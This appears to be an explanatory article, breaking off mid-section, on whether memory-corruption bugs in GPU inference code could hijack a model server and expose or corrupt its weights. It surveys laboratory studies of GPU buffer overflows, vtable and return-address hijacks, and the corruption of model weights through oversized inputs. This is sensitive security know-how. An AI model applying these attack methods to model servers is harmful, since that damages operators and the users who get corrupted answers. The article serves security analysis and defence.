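# Can memory-corruption exploits in GPU inference code hijack a model server and expose its weights?

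## How a model server handles a request, and where the weights sit

A model server, or inference server, is the software and machine that load a trained model and use it to answer requests. The model consists mostly of a very large number of learned values called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. A company that sells access to a model over the internet therefore wants to keep the weights secret, but the server must hold them in memory while it takes input from strangers.

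Much of the code that does the heavy computation is written in C++ or CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for programs that run on its graphics processors (GPUs). In these languages, the programmer must make sure that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. If the programmer makes a mistake, an unexpected input can make the program write to memory it should not touch. This is called memory corruption, and attackers have used it to take over programs on ordinary processors for more than three decades. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) cites reports from Google and Microsoft that attribute about 70% of the security issues the two companies fixed in their products to memory errors. Whether a crafted request could take over a model server and expose its weights depends first on which code handles the request and what that code can access.

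### The path of a request

vLLM, an open-source server for language models, makes a good example because its design is public. In CUDA's terms, the ordinary processor (CPU) and its memory are the host, and the GPU and its memory are the device. The host process is the program on the CPU that receives requests and sends work to the GPU. In vLLM it is really a small family of processes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* lists an API server that faces the network, an engine core that plans the work, and one worker for each GPU, so a machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes. Speed is a large part of the reason for the split. vLLM's developers report that a small model can finish a round of GPU work in about 5 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, and at that pace slow host code would leave an expensive chip idle.

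A request arrives at the API server over HTTP with a prompt, settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and perhaps an image or a sound clip. The API server loads and decodes any media, using eight threads by default. Decoding turns a compressed file, whose header gives properties such as width and height, into a plain array of numbers. Python code directs this process, but older libraries written in C or C++ usually do the decoding.

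The server next tokenizes the text, cutting it into short pieces and replacing each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the following steps through the code as of August 2025. The server gives the request an ID, packs the tokens together with the settings and puts the request in a waiting queue. If the output must follow a formal grammar, a third-party library compiles that grammar before the model starts.

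The engine core then decides which requests to run in the next step. It also allocates space in the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the server has already processed so that it need not compute them again. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens. A prompt of 17 tokens needs two blocks, which may lie far apart, so a block table records where they are. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scheme, in which the scheduler sends every worker the token integers and the block tables at each step.

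The worker copies these into GPU memory and launches GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU in many parallel threads, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. One kernel saves new results at the positions given in the block table, and another uses the same table to read earlier results, so the table's entries work much like addresses. The sender does not choose the entries but does choose the prompt's length, which determines how many entries there are and how far through the table the kernels go.

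At the end of the pass, the model outputs a score for every possible next token. The worker samples a token and returns its integer ID to the scheduler, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The host process turns the IDs back into text and streams it to the user.

| Step | Main language | What the sender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the HTTP request | Python | All of the request's contents |
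| Decoding images, audio or video | Python calling C and C++ libraries | All the bytes of the file |
| Tokenizing | Python, often calling compiled code | The text |
| Compiling a requested grammar | Third-party library | The grammar |
| Scheduling and assigning cache blocks | Python | Lengths and settings |
| Preparing tensors and launching kernels | Python and PyTorch's C++ core | Token integers, array shapes and values |
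| Running the model | CUDA kernels | The same values, now in GPU memory |
| Turning tokens back into text | Python, often calling compiled code | Only indirectly, through the prompt |

vLLM's own code was mostly Python at the start. Kwon and colleagues counted 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 lines of C++ and CUDA. That count excludes the media decoders, NVIDIA's own libraries and PyTorch, the general machine-learning library underneath vLLM, so it is a poor measure of how much unsafe code a request passes through.

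The sender has less control over the data at later stages. A media decoder receives bytes that a stranger chose individually. By the time an ordinary text prompt reaches the GPU, it is a list of integers from a known range, and the server has checked its length against a limit. This leaves less room for malformed input, but a kernel can still mishandle an allowed length. Gordic also notes that vLLM has input types for ready-made tokens and for embeddings, the arrays of numbers that a model converts its tokens into. Strangers who can submit these have more direct control over what the kernels process.

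Some developers are moving the front of the server to Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors by design. According to vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)*, an optional Rust program can replace the Python serving layer, and its source has been in the main repository since version 0.23.0. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which serves models across many machines, has a similar front end that takes the HTTP request, tokenizes it and routes it onward, according to NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow*. NVIDIA says Dynamo's default preprocessor is also written in Rust.

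Python and Rust are both memory-safe, so replacing Python with Rust mostly improves speed. The risk is in the C, C++ and CUDA code that both call. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows that using a memory-safe language in one part of a package does not fix unsafe code in its other libraries.

### GPU memory and the weights

A GPU has memory chips separate from the CPU's. Code running on the GPU can access several memory spaces, and three of them matter most here.

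Global memory holds tens of gigabytes, and every thread of a kernel can read and write it. According to NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels*, data in global memory stays there until the program frees it or ends. Local memory belongs to a single thread and lasts only as long as the kernel. It holds the thread's stack, where functions keep their working variables. Shared memory is a small, fast area on the chip that a group of threads, called a thread block, can access. It also lasts only as long as the kernel.

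Local memory is named for the thread that is supposed to use it, but it physically lies in the same chips as global memory. On an NVIDIA RTX 3080, Guo and colleagues found that an out-of-bounds access in one memory space could reach data in another, and that one thread could even reach a different thread's local memory. They had switched off address randomization to simplify the analysis, so this part of their work shows how the hardware resolves addresses but does not by itself show how easily an attacker could target a specific address.

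The worker loads the weights into global memory once, at startup, and leaves them there between requests because fetching them repeatedly would be slow. A language model writes one token at a time, and in the basic scheme each new token takes another pass through the whole model. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a model with 13 billion parameters, whose weights take up 26 GB. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes, and fetching the weights from CPU memory over a typical connection would add roughly a second to each one. On a GPU with 40 GB, the weights fill about 65% of the memory, and the KV cache takes up most of the rest.

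CUDA kernels can read constant memory but can't write to it. This would suit a model's weights, which never change during serving, but constant memory typically holds 64 kilobytes, which is too small for them.

Besides the weights, global memory holds the GPU program's code, which the driver loads before the program starts, and the KV cache, which contains data from many users' conversations. A running GPU program has a single page table, which maps the addresses its code uses to locations in physical memory. Kernels that process an untrusted user's tokens can therefore access the weights. They need this access to multiply the tokens by the weights, so the arrangement isn't a flaw, but a kernel that uses a wrong address may access something valuable.

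The separation between GPU and CPU memory is firmer. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes a single address space for both, so any address identifies a place in one memory or the other. But when a program explicitly reserves memory on one side, only code on that side can use it, and the host has to copy data across. The exception is unified memory, which a program can set up for both sides to use.

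### What memory corruption is

Suppose a program reserves memory for eight numbers from a request, and the slot right after them holds the address of the function it will run next. If a request contains nine numbers and the code doesn't check the count, the ninth number overwrites that address, and the program will soon jump to wherever that number points.

The reserved space is called a buffer, and writing past its end is a buffer overflow. "Out-of-bounds" is the broader term for any read or write outside the block of memory the code was meant to use. The address in the ninth place is a function pointer. If the program had stored only a price there, the same mistake would have produced a wrong price rather than a hijack.

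Programs keep code addresses in other places too. When one function calls another, the program usually saves a return address on the stack, which marks where the first function resumes afterwards. C++ objects often contain a pointer to a vtable, a table of function pointers that the program uses to find the object's methods. An attacker who overwrites that pointer can make the program look up its next function in a forged table. Taking over a program in any of these ways is called a control-flow hijack.

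One comparison fixes the bug in the example. In the sample kernel in NVIDIA's guide, which adds two lists of numbers, each thread works out which element it should handle and does nothing if that position is past the end of the list. The check is needed because programmers often launch more threads than there are elements. CUDA now also offers tile kernels, a style of programming in which the system silently discards ordinary writes that fall outside an array. Tile kernels do not replace the older style, which some algorithms still need.

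*Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) breaks memory-corruption attacks into steps. First, a pointer becomes invalid, either because it has moved past the end of its object or because the program has already freed that object. The program then reads or writes through the pointer. To hijack the program, the attacker must replace a stored code address with a useful one, and the program must then use it. Each standard defence tries to block one of these steps.

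In code injection, the oldest method, the attacker sends instructions along with the input and makes the program jump to them. Non-executable data blocks this because the processor does not run instructions from memory marked as data. Attackers responded with code reuse, which strings together fragments of code already in the program. The best-known form is return-oriented programming (ROP), named after the return instructions that link the fragments.

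Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes both methods harder by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker does not know what to write into the ninth place. It fails if the attacker can learn those addresses. If the program in the example also sends its eight numbers back, and a bug makes it send nine, this out-of-bounds read puts the secret address in the reply. Szekeres and colleagues call such leaks the fundamental line of attack against every defence that relies on randomness.

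A stack canary is a secret value that sits between a function's variables and its return address. An overflow that runs straight through to the return address also changes the canary, which the program checks before the function returns. The check typically slows the program by less than 1%, which helps explain why canaries are so common. They do not protect against a bug that lets the attacker write to a chosen position without overwriting the canary, and they do not protect function pointers elsewhere.

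These defences were developed for CPUs, and GPUs have fewer and weaker ones. Even where all of them work, some attacks do not need a hijack. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, sorts complete exploits into information leaks, code injection, code reuse and data-only attacks. In a data-only attack, the program runs its own instructions in the proper order but uses values that the attacker has changed. The textbook example is a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. The weights on a model server are also data that the program treats as correct.

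A memory-corruption attack differs from an adversarial example, which is probably the more familiar way to attack a model through its input. An adversarial example might be a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to mislabel it. The software works as intended, loading the right weights, doing the right arithmetic and staying inside its buffers, but the answer is still wrong. The weakness is in what the model learned, so a software patch will not fix it. A request that triggers memory corruption instead exploits a mistake in the program around the model, such as a missing bounds check, and the model may never run. Retraining will not fix that mistake.

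An overflow that overwrites part of the weights can make the model give wrong answers, as an adversarial example can. Because the corrupted weights stay in memory, other people's requests can also go wrong until the server loads a clean copy. An adversarial example affects only the answer to the request that contains it.

### From a bug to stolen weights

"Vulnerable to memory corruption" can mean anything from a server that crashes to a server that gives away its model. It helps to ask how far an attack got:

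1. Memory corruption: a request makes the server's code write where it should not.
2. GPU hijack: the attacker decides which instructions run on the GPU.
3. Host hijack: the attacker decides which instructions run in the host process.
4. Weight theft: the attacker reads the weights and gets them off the machine.

Most memory corruption probably never leads to a hijack. The stray write may hit something unimportant, or it may crash the server, which disrupts service but doesn't help an attacker steal the weights. CISA lists corrupted data, exposed secrets, crashes and unauthorized code execution as possible results of a buffer overflow, and the result depends on what lies next to the buffer. To hijack the server, the attacker also needs some control over the value written, a useful address to redirect execution to, and a way past any active defences.

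Hijacking code on the GPU does not give an attacker control of the host process. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) models such an attack on a program that works like a simple inference server, taking input, launching a kernel and returning the kernel's output. The paper assumes that input can trigger a memory bug in the GPU code, while the host code may be free of errors. The whole attack then takes place on the GPU.

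An attacker in that position could do a lot of damage, because GPU code can reach the weights. But the attacker would still have to get them off the server, and an ordinary kernel cannot open a file or a network connection. It writes its results to global memory, and the host process controls what gets copied from there and what gets sent to the user. For a language model, that output is normally a stream of tokens. To get further, the attacker needs either a way to smuggle the weights out through that narrow output or a weakness in the boundary between GPU and host, such as memory that both can write.

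An attacker who hijacks a process on the host gets much closer to the weights, but how close depends on the process. In vLLM, the workers load the weights, and a worker can use CUDA to copy GPU memory back to the host. The API server does not load the weights, so an attacker who controls only that process still has to reach a worker or the files from which the workers loaded the model. vLLM's documentation describes the separate processes as a way to divide work and raise throughput, and relying on them as a security barrier would be rash. If the model is large, a single worker holds only part of the weights. In an example from vLLM's documentation, a model with 405 billion parameters has about 810 GB of weights, spread over 16 GPUs at roughly 50 GB each. The attacker would also have to send all of that over the network without being stopped.

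The stages also need not come in order. A bug in an image decoder corrupts memory in the host process before the GPU has received anything, and if the attacker can exploit it, the attack goes straight from memory corruption to host hijack. The GPU's peculiarities don't matter on that route, so the attacker doesn't need to know NVIDIA's instruction set. The attacker faces the usual CPU defences and can try the known ways around them.

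An out-of-bounds read can leak data without corrupting or hijacking anything. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, exposed cryptographic keys this way. A key is only a few hundred or a few thousand bytes long and may fit into a single reply. A leak of the same size on a model server would yield a tiny fraction of the weights. To copy all the weights, the attacker would have to repeat the leak an enormous number of times, each time hitting the right part of memory.

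## The first function-pointer and vtable overwrites on a GPU, 2015 and 2016

Before 2015, GPU security research mostly dealt with malware that used the GPU's computing power and with data leaks from GPU programs. Miele (2015), in *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, asked whether an attacker could exploit classic C and C++ buffer overflows in ordinary GPU code, and knew of no earlier work on the question. Di, Sun and Chen (2016), in *A Study of Overflow Vulnerabilities on GPUs*, looked at overflows that cross from one thread or kernel to another.

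Both studies used small test programs that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Neither tested inference software, and the GPUs are now more than ten years old. The studies are mostly of historical interest, but they showed that a buffer overflow on a GPU can be used to hijack a program's control flow.

### Miele's stack overflow

Miele used an Asus GTX Titan Black, a graphics card with 2,880 cores, and compiled the test programs with version 6.5 of nvcc, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler. The CPU and GPU had separate memory. NVIDIA had released a disassembler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable instructions, but had not documented what the instructions did, so Miele had to work much of it out by trial and error.

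In the first test program, a GPU function copied numbers from its input into a fixed-size array on the stack without checking the input's stated length, so a long input ran past the end of the array into a list of eight function pointers. The function then computed a hash, a number that depends on all the values in the array, and used it to choose which of the eight functions to call. The program also contained a ninth function, meant only for an administrator, which Miele left switched off.

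A moderately long input overwrote some of the pointers but not the one the program was about to use, so the program gave its normal answer. When Miele made the input one value longer, the overflow reached that pointer and the GPU ran the administrator's function. With several threads running, the overflow hijacked all of them.

The functions stayed at the same addresses from run to run, relative to the start of the program's code, and Miele could find them with the disassembler, so there was no need to defeat address randomization. Because the overwritten pointer could point anywhere in the program's code, Miele thought return-oriented programming was possible in theory, but did not build such an attack.

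This was a limited GPU hijack, because GPU code has no operating system to call. Miele thought an attacker might instead aim to falsify a calculation or make threads run a different part of the program.

### Why a virtual call can become a hijack

Few programs keep a list of function pointers next to an input buffer, but C++ programs often store code addresses less visibly because of a feature called virtual functions.

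Suppose a drawing program has circles and squares, and each type has its own method for computing area. If the program works through a list containing both, the compiler can't determine which method each shape will need. The programmer therefore marks the method as virtual, and the program chooses the right version as it runs.

The program makes that choice through vtables. Each type has a vtable, and every object contains a hidden pointer to the one for its type, according to *Virtual Functions*, a guide for users of the scientific programming library Kokkos.

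The program normally doesn't check that the hidden pointer still leads to the right table. The pointer is stored with the object's ordinary data, so an overflow from a neighbouring buffer can change it. Making the real table read-only does not prevent this, because the attacker can point the object to a forged table instead. The change takes effect when the program next calls one of the object's virtual methods and jumps to an address from the forged table.

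Miele's second test program placed a buffer and a C++ object next to each other on the heap, the area where a program reserves memory as it runs. The input was too long for the buffer and contained a forged table and a new value for the object's hidden pointer. When the program called the object's methods, it ran a function that should have been unreachable.

For this to work, Miele had to know where the forged table would be in memory. Adding print statements to the program showed that the GPU placed the buffer at a predictable address. A remote attacker could not add print statements to someone else's server, but might learn the address by running the program on a similar machine.

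Later research suggests that the attack may be harder on some GPUs than Miele's test implies. In *Characterizing Massively Parallel Polymorphism*, Zhang, Alawneh and Rogers studied compiled programs on a GPU from NVIDIA's Volta generation, released in 2017, and found that a virtual call goes through two tables. The object points to a table in global memory, whose entries lead to a second table, in constant memory, that holds the code addresses. CUDA needs both tables because each kernel has its own copy of a method's code at its own address, and a kernel may use an object that another kernel created.

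With two tables, an attacker probably couldn't write code addresses into a forged table as Miele did, because the kernel reads those addresses from memory it can't write to. But the object's hidden pointer would still be exposed. Zhang and colleagues studied speed and did not test attacks. They thought the design had changed little since NVIDIA first supported virtual functions, so it is unclear why Miele saw code addresses in the first table.

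### Overflows between threads and kernels

In Miele's tests, each thread overflowed its own memory. A model server handles requests from many people at once, so it also matters whether an overflow in one thread can affect another. Di and colleagues tested this on an NVIDIA GTX 750 Ti with CUDA 7.5.

Their stack test resembled Miele's, except that the oversized input came from another kernel. A malicious kernel left data in global memory, and a second kernel copied it into an array on its own stack without checking the length. The overflow replaced a function pointer, so the second kernel ran the attacker's chosen function. The attack required the victim to read memory that the attacker could write. With the data in shared memory, it therefore worked only between threads in the same block, and with the data in local memory, other threads could not carry it out.

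The GPU placed heap memory for different threads side by side, so an attacker could overwrite another thread's data without needing the victim to copy anything. Di and colleagues gave each of two threads a buffer and a C++ object, and showed that overflowing one thread's buffer could change the vtable pointer in the other thread's object. They reported that threads in different blocks, and even in different kernels, could also overwrite each other's heap data.

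They also ran two kernels in sequence. The first overflowed its buffer and finished. The second allocated memory and received the same addresses, which still held the old contents. When it made a call through that memory, the attacker's function ran. But the second kernel had not initialized the memory before using it. C++ normally writes a new vtable pointer when it creates an object, which would have overwritten the attacker's value.

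In another test, the two kernels ran at the same time and one overwrote an object belonging to the other. The researchers made the victim kernel pause between setting up the object and using it, which gave the attacking kernel time to overwrite it. A real attacker would have to get the timing right without that pause.

The kernels in Di and colleagues' test ran in separate streams, which are queues of work inside one CUDA program, so they shared a page table. Di and colleagues saw the setup as typical of a cloud where customers share a GPU, but the test does not show that one customer's program could reach another's. The setup is closer to a model server, where one program's kernels process many people's requests.

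The researchers also showed how a bounds check can fail. Their program stored the input's length in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255. A length of zero passed the check, but the code then subtracted one and the value wrapped around to 255, so the program copied far too much data and overwrote a function pointer.

Some CPU attacks did not work on GPUs. Format-string attacks exploit the way a program prints text, but the GPU's print function sends its text to the host. Attacks on C++ exception handling were impossible because GPU code did not support exceptions. CUDA-MEMCHECK, NVIDIA's debugging tool at the time, caught the heap overflows but missed the stack overflows, and was too slow for everyday use. *GMOD*, by Di, Sun and colleagues, later presented a detector that looks for overflows while GPU programs run.

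### Return addresses and injected code

Miele could not find where the GPU kept return addresses, and concluded that the classic attack of overwriting one did not seem feasible. Attempts to run instructions placed in the input buffer also failed, which suggested that the GPU kept code and data apart. Di and colleagues thought it would be difficult to inject code into a running kernel.

For this reason, Miele wrote that the analysis "does not expose any concrete threat", and Di and colleagues did not consider direct exploitation feasible on the CUDA platform of the time. Both warned that this could change as GPUs gained features and became more like CPUs.

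Guo and colleagues found that neither of the early studies' conclusions, about return addresses and about injected code, held on the newer GPUs they tested. The early studies had used GPUs that predate Volta, the architecture in which NVIDIA introduced a new instruction set and doubled instruction length from 8 to 16 bytes.

### How often inference kernels use indirect calls

Miele's methods work only if the kernel calls a function through a pointer or vtable after the overflow. In this kind of call, known as an indirect call, the program looks up the destination as it runs. Many optimized kernels probably have no indirect calls, mainly because these calls are slow.

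GPU compilers have traditionally avoided function calls by inlining, which copies a function's instructions into the place that would have called it. Kang, Alawneh and colleagues note in *Concurrency-Aware Register Stacks for Efficient GPU Function Calls* that older GPU programs were small enough for compilers to inline everything. An inlined function leaves no call to redirect and no return address to overwrite.

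Aggressive inlining is becoming harder to sustain as programs grow. Kang and colleagues counted 3,760 GPU functions in the source code of CUTLASS, an NVIDIA machine-learning library, and 27,469 in RAPIDS, a larger collection of NVIDIA-supported libraries. For a set of 22 programs, aggressive inlining made compiling and linking take about ten times as long and made the compiled code 54% larger. If compilers inline less, kernels will contain more calls and returns. Most of those calls could still have fixed destinations, so they would not necessarily add function pointers.

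Virtual calls are especially slow. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, programs that used them ran 77% slower on average than programs with the same functions inlined. Thousands of threads have to look up each call's destination in memory, and the memory system can't keep up. This slowdown is a strong reason to avoid virtual calls in a kernel that runs for every token. Other GPU software does use them, including NVIDIA's OptiX rendering library, and a GitHub search found more than 35,000 virtual functions written for GPUs.

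Source code doesn't reliably show how many indirect calls remain after compilation. *WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined compiled code as part of building a defence against GPU hijacks. Across 77 CUDA binaries, it found 51,621 instructions or short sequences that control program flow. Only 160, about 0.3%, were indirect calls or jumps. A separate audit found that 86 of 125 pieces of compiled code had no returns or indirect transfers for an attacker to hijack.

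The most relevant figures for inference come from 53 kernels compiled with Triton, a language and compiler for machine-learning kernels that is unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. These kernels contained no returns, but the analysis recorded six entries for indirect transfers whose possible destinations it could not determine. These transfers could be jumps within a function rather than calls through a function pointer.

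Santos-Grueiro found function-pointer tables in real GPU software too, mostly scientific and graphics code. One example is SV-Sim, a quantum-circuit simulator from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which stores function pointers for the operations it simulates. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately corrupted one of them, the GPU ran the substituted code. The main tests used an RTX 4070 laptop GPU, so overwriting a function pointer still works on hardware much newer than Miele's. The experiment did not show that a user's input could cause the corruption.

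These figures suggest that a typical optimized inference kernel is a poor target for a function-pointer or vtable overwrite. However, the binaries were samples, benchmarks, libraries and individual kernels rather than complete model servers, so a particular server could still be vulnerable if a custom kernel contains even one reachable pointer.

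## Laboratory attacks in which a request changed a model's weights, 2021 and 2024

The attacks of 2015 and 2016 worked on small test programs without neural networks, but two later projects attacked deep-learning software. In *Mind control attack* (2021), Park, Kwon and colleagues made predictions in three popular frameworks no better than random guesses. In 2024, Guo and colleagues sent oversized inputs to image classifiers on a server GPU and changed their weights, so that later requests from other users would get wrong answers.

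Guo and colleagues wrote that they had "not identified any overflow vulnerabilities" in the deep-learning frameworks, so they added a faulty function of their own and exploited it. Their experiment shows how much damage such a bug could do, but not whether any real model server has one.

Only the 2024 attack changed weights. Later descriptions of the 2021 attack indicate that it disabled the code that uses the weights. Both attacks were meant to degrade a model's answers, and neither showed that a model could be stolen.

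### Overwriting a model without a hijack

*Hacking Neural Networks*, a 2019 tutorial, had already described a simpler attack. Images that users send are stored in global memory along with the model. If a program places an incoming image just before the model and doesn't check the image's size, an image that is too long overflows into the weights. The overflow changes the model directly, so the attacker doesn't need a function pointer or a return address.

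GPU hardware still allows this kind of mistake. In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate memory error, and ran them on three NVIDIA GPUs. The newest was a GH200, from the Hopper generation used in many data centers. On every GPU, 134 of the 149 errors had a visible effect. They explain that an out-of-bounds access can pass from one valid buffer in global memory into another without touching unmapped memory, which would stop it.

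A plain overflow overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, tried out-of-bounds writes on small buffers in unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share. A write that landed in the padding after a buffer had no effect. A write past the padding but within the same 2 MB region succeeded, and a write beyond that region stopped the kernel with an error. An overflow might therefore reach the model, or it might harmlessly overwrite scratch data. An attacker who wants to change chosen weights anywhere in GPU memory needs more control, and hijacking the GPU is one way to get it.

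### The Mind Control Attack

Park and colleagues described their work as the first practical attack to exploit deep-learning frameworks directly through GPU memory. It worked on TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe, though CNTK and Caffe have since largely gone out of use. According to Guo and colleagues, the experiments used a GTX 950 and a GTX 1050, both consumer graphics cards that predate Nvidia's Volta architecture.

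According to Lee and colleagues, the attack used buffer overflows in GPU kernels, the functions that run on a GPU, to run code of the attacker's choice. *ShadowScope* (2025), which presents a detector for tampered kernels, breaks the attack into steps. The attacker first hijacks a kernel, often by overwriting a function pointer, as Miele had done. The attacker's code then overwrites some of the model's own kernels with instructions that do nothing. This second step was possible because the GPU let a running program write to the memory that held its code, as Park and colleagues discovered.

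Each layer of a neural network works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. If the kernel for one layer does nothing, the next layer gets the wrong numbers and passes wrong results to later layers. The final answer can be meaningless even though most of the network still works as designed.

This version of the attack damages the program's code and can leave the weights unchanged. Comparing the weights with the original file would then show no difference, and reloading them would not fix the problem. The operator would have to reload the code too, most simply by restarting the process.

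*ShadowScope* carried out a version of the attack on a Tesla V100, a data-center GPU, and recorded the GPU's activity while it ran CifarNet, a small image classifier. A normal run showed eight separate kernels, the second of which was missing from the attacked run.

*Research on security of GPU memory in deep learning systems* (Park, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the South Korean university KAIST, demonstrated the attack against DjiNN, an inference server for deep learning. This came closer to a server attack than a test on a framework alone, since a framework can run on a researcher's desktop with no outside users. The attack got as far as running arbitrary code on the GPU and ruining the predictions, and it did not depend on taking over the host process.

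### The attacker and the server in the 2024 experiment

Guo and colleagues assume that the victim is a program that receives requests from remote users, runs them through a neural network on an NVIDIA GPU and sends back the answers. The attacker is one of these users and can only send requests. They also assume that at least one GPU kernel that handles the requests has a memory-corruption bug that the attacker can trigger. The attacker wants to change the weights and so spoil the answers that other users get.

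They also assumed that the attacker knows where the weights are in GPU memory. An attacker can find this out by running the same setup if the service uses a public model on public software, but has to work out the layout some other way if the company keeps its model secret. The assumption is therefore weakest for secret models, which are the only ones worth stealing.

The test server had an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU released in 2020. The classifier ran inside a virtual machine and used the GPU through vGPU, NVIDIA's software that gives virtual machines access to a physical GPU. Guo and colleagues called this a common setup for running models in the cloud.

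Using vGPU made the attack easier. Address randomization was on, as it is by default, but it has no effect under vGPU, so code and data landed at the same addresses each time. An attacker who had studied one GPU could use what they learned against others of the same generation running the same version of CUDA. On a server without vGPU, randomization works for most code and data, which would make at least one of the two methods below harder.

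Before the attack, the researchers had confirmed the weaknesses in GPU memory on five GPUs, from the V100 (2017) to the RTX 4090 (2022). They reported their findings to NVIDIA in October 2023. NVIDIA acknowledged the work and asked when the results would become public.

### How an oversized image changed the weights

If a classifier expects images of 256 by 512 pixels and a user sends one of 512 by 1,024, the server has to shrink it before classifying it. In the scenario Guo and colleagues chose, an extra layer of the network does this on the GPU, and the size of its calculation depends on the size of the user's image.

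The calculation multiplies a matrix by a vector, a list of numbers. Many threads split the work, and each copies its share of the vector from global memory into a fixed-size array on its own stack. The planted mistake was that the function never checked whether the share would fit in the array.

When the image was large enough, the copy ran past the end of the array and overwrote the thread's return address. When the function finished, the thread jumped to the new address. The researchers used this jump in two ways.

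The first was code injection. The image data included GPU instructions, and the forged return address sent the thread to them. The GPU ran them because it did not separate memory for data from memory for code. The instructions overwrote the weights, and the attacker could choose which weights to change and their new values.

The second was return-oriented programming, a form of code reuse. The return address led to a fragment of code already on the GPU that wrote a number to memory. The attacker could choose which weight to overwrite but not the number written. Each run of the fragment changed only a small part of the model, so the attack repeated it many times. If the stack didn't have room for all the repetitions in one request, the attacker could send several requests.

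In both cases the server could go on answering other users' requests with the altered weights.

### What happened to the image classifiers

The researchers tested four vision models. ResNet-18 and VGG-19 classified images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT) classified images from ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand categories, so guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

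Guo and colleagues changed weights only in each model's first layer. The table gives the accuracy they measured after changing different shares of that layer, with and without control over the new values.

| Model | Unaltered | Chosen values, 10% of weights | Chosen values, 100% | Uncontrolled values, 10% | Uncontrolled values, 50% | Uncontrolled values, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 81.65% | 10.83% |
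| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 59.01% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 80.64% | 65.33% |
| ViT | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 90.33% | 88.54% |

Replacing a tenth of the first layer's weights with chosen values was enough to reduce ResNet-18 and the ViT to guessing. Most weights in a neural network are very small numbers, so the researchers used a large one, which dominated the rest of the calculation.

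The attack had to change very few weights. In the usual design of ResNet-18, the first layer has fewer than 10,000 of the model's roughly 11 million weights, so a tenth of that layer is fewer than 1,000. Attacking the first layer is effective because every later layer depends on its output.

ResNet-50 held up much better, and it isn't clear why. It was still right 44% of the time with its whole first layer overwritten, which is hundreds of times better than chance. This partial accuracy might be worse for the people relying on it, because the classifier could stay in service longer than one that is nearly always wrong, which users would quickly notice.

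The attack with uncontrolled values did far less harm at first. The ViT still scored 92.78% with a tenth of its first-layer weights overwritten, and 88.54% with all of them overwritten. This was partly luck, because the code fragment happened to write a small number close to most of the original weights. A fragment that wrote a large number would presumably have done more damage.

Guo and colleagues concluded that this second attack left accuracy largely unaffected, which is fair for the ViT but understates the effect on the other models. VGG-19 lost almost 9 percentage points of accuracy when a tenth of the layer changed and about 21 when a fifth did. Overwriting the whole layer reduced both VGG-19 and ResNet-18 to chance accuracy. An attacker who only wants to break one of those two models doesn't need to control the values written, as long as the attack can reach every weight in the layer.

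The experiment did not test subtler changes. An attacker who controls the values could in principle adjust a model so that it fails only on certain images, for example. Unlike overwriting the weights with a large number, this requires knowing what the weights do as well as where they are.

### The tests on language models

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to the language models Flan-T5-Small, Flan-T5-Base and Flan-T5-Large. They again assumed an overflow in the code that prepares the input, this time in a step that might, for example, clean up noisy text. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

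When the attacker could choose the values, all three models' scores fell to the level of guessing. When the attacker could not control the values, the most extensive setting lowered Flan-T5-Small from 29.5% to 28.2%, Flan-T5-Base from 34.2% to 29.5% and Flan-T5-Large from 42.0% to 35.0%. The researchers called this effect limited.

These models scored not far above chance before the attack, so the drops in points understate the damage. Flan-T5-Small started less than 5 points above chance. Flan-T5-Large started 17 points above chance and lost 7, or about two fifths of that margin.

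The appendix shows that the attack isn't limited to image classifiers, but it is weak evidence about modern language-model services. The largest of the three models has under a billion parameters and fits easily on one GPU. If a model is spread across many GPUs, a hijacked kernel on one of them would directly reach only part of the weights. This may not matter much for tampering, since damage to one part of a model can spoil the whole model's output.

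### How realistic the planted bug was

Missing bounds checks are a common programming error, and Guo and colleagues thought it likely that the frameworks contain exploitable memory bugs, because CUDA closely resembles C and C++. But their example was a specific kind of bug in a specific kind of function, and several of its features may be uncommon in real inference code.

The attack needed an array on a thread's stack. In *GPUArmor*, Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2025) looked at 28 GPU kernels that NVIDIA's product groups use to guide the design of new chips. None of them used local memory, where the stack is kept. GPUs have so many registers, the small storage slots inside the processor, that compilers can usually keep a thread's variables there. Stack arrays are also less useful because threads can't share them. The 28 kernels came from scientific computing, 5G decoding and graphics,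 so they are only indirect evidence about AI serving.

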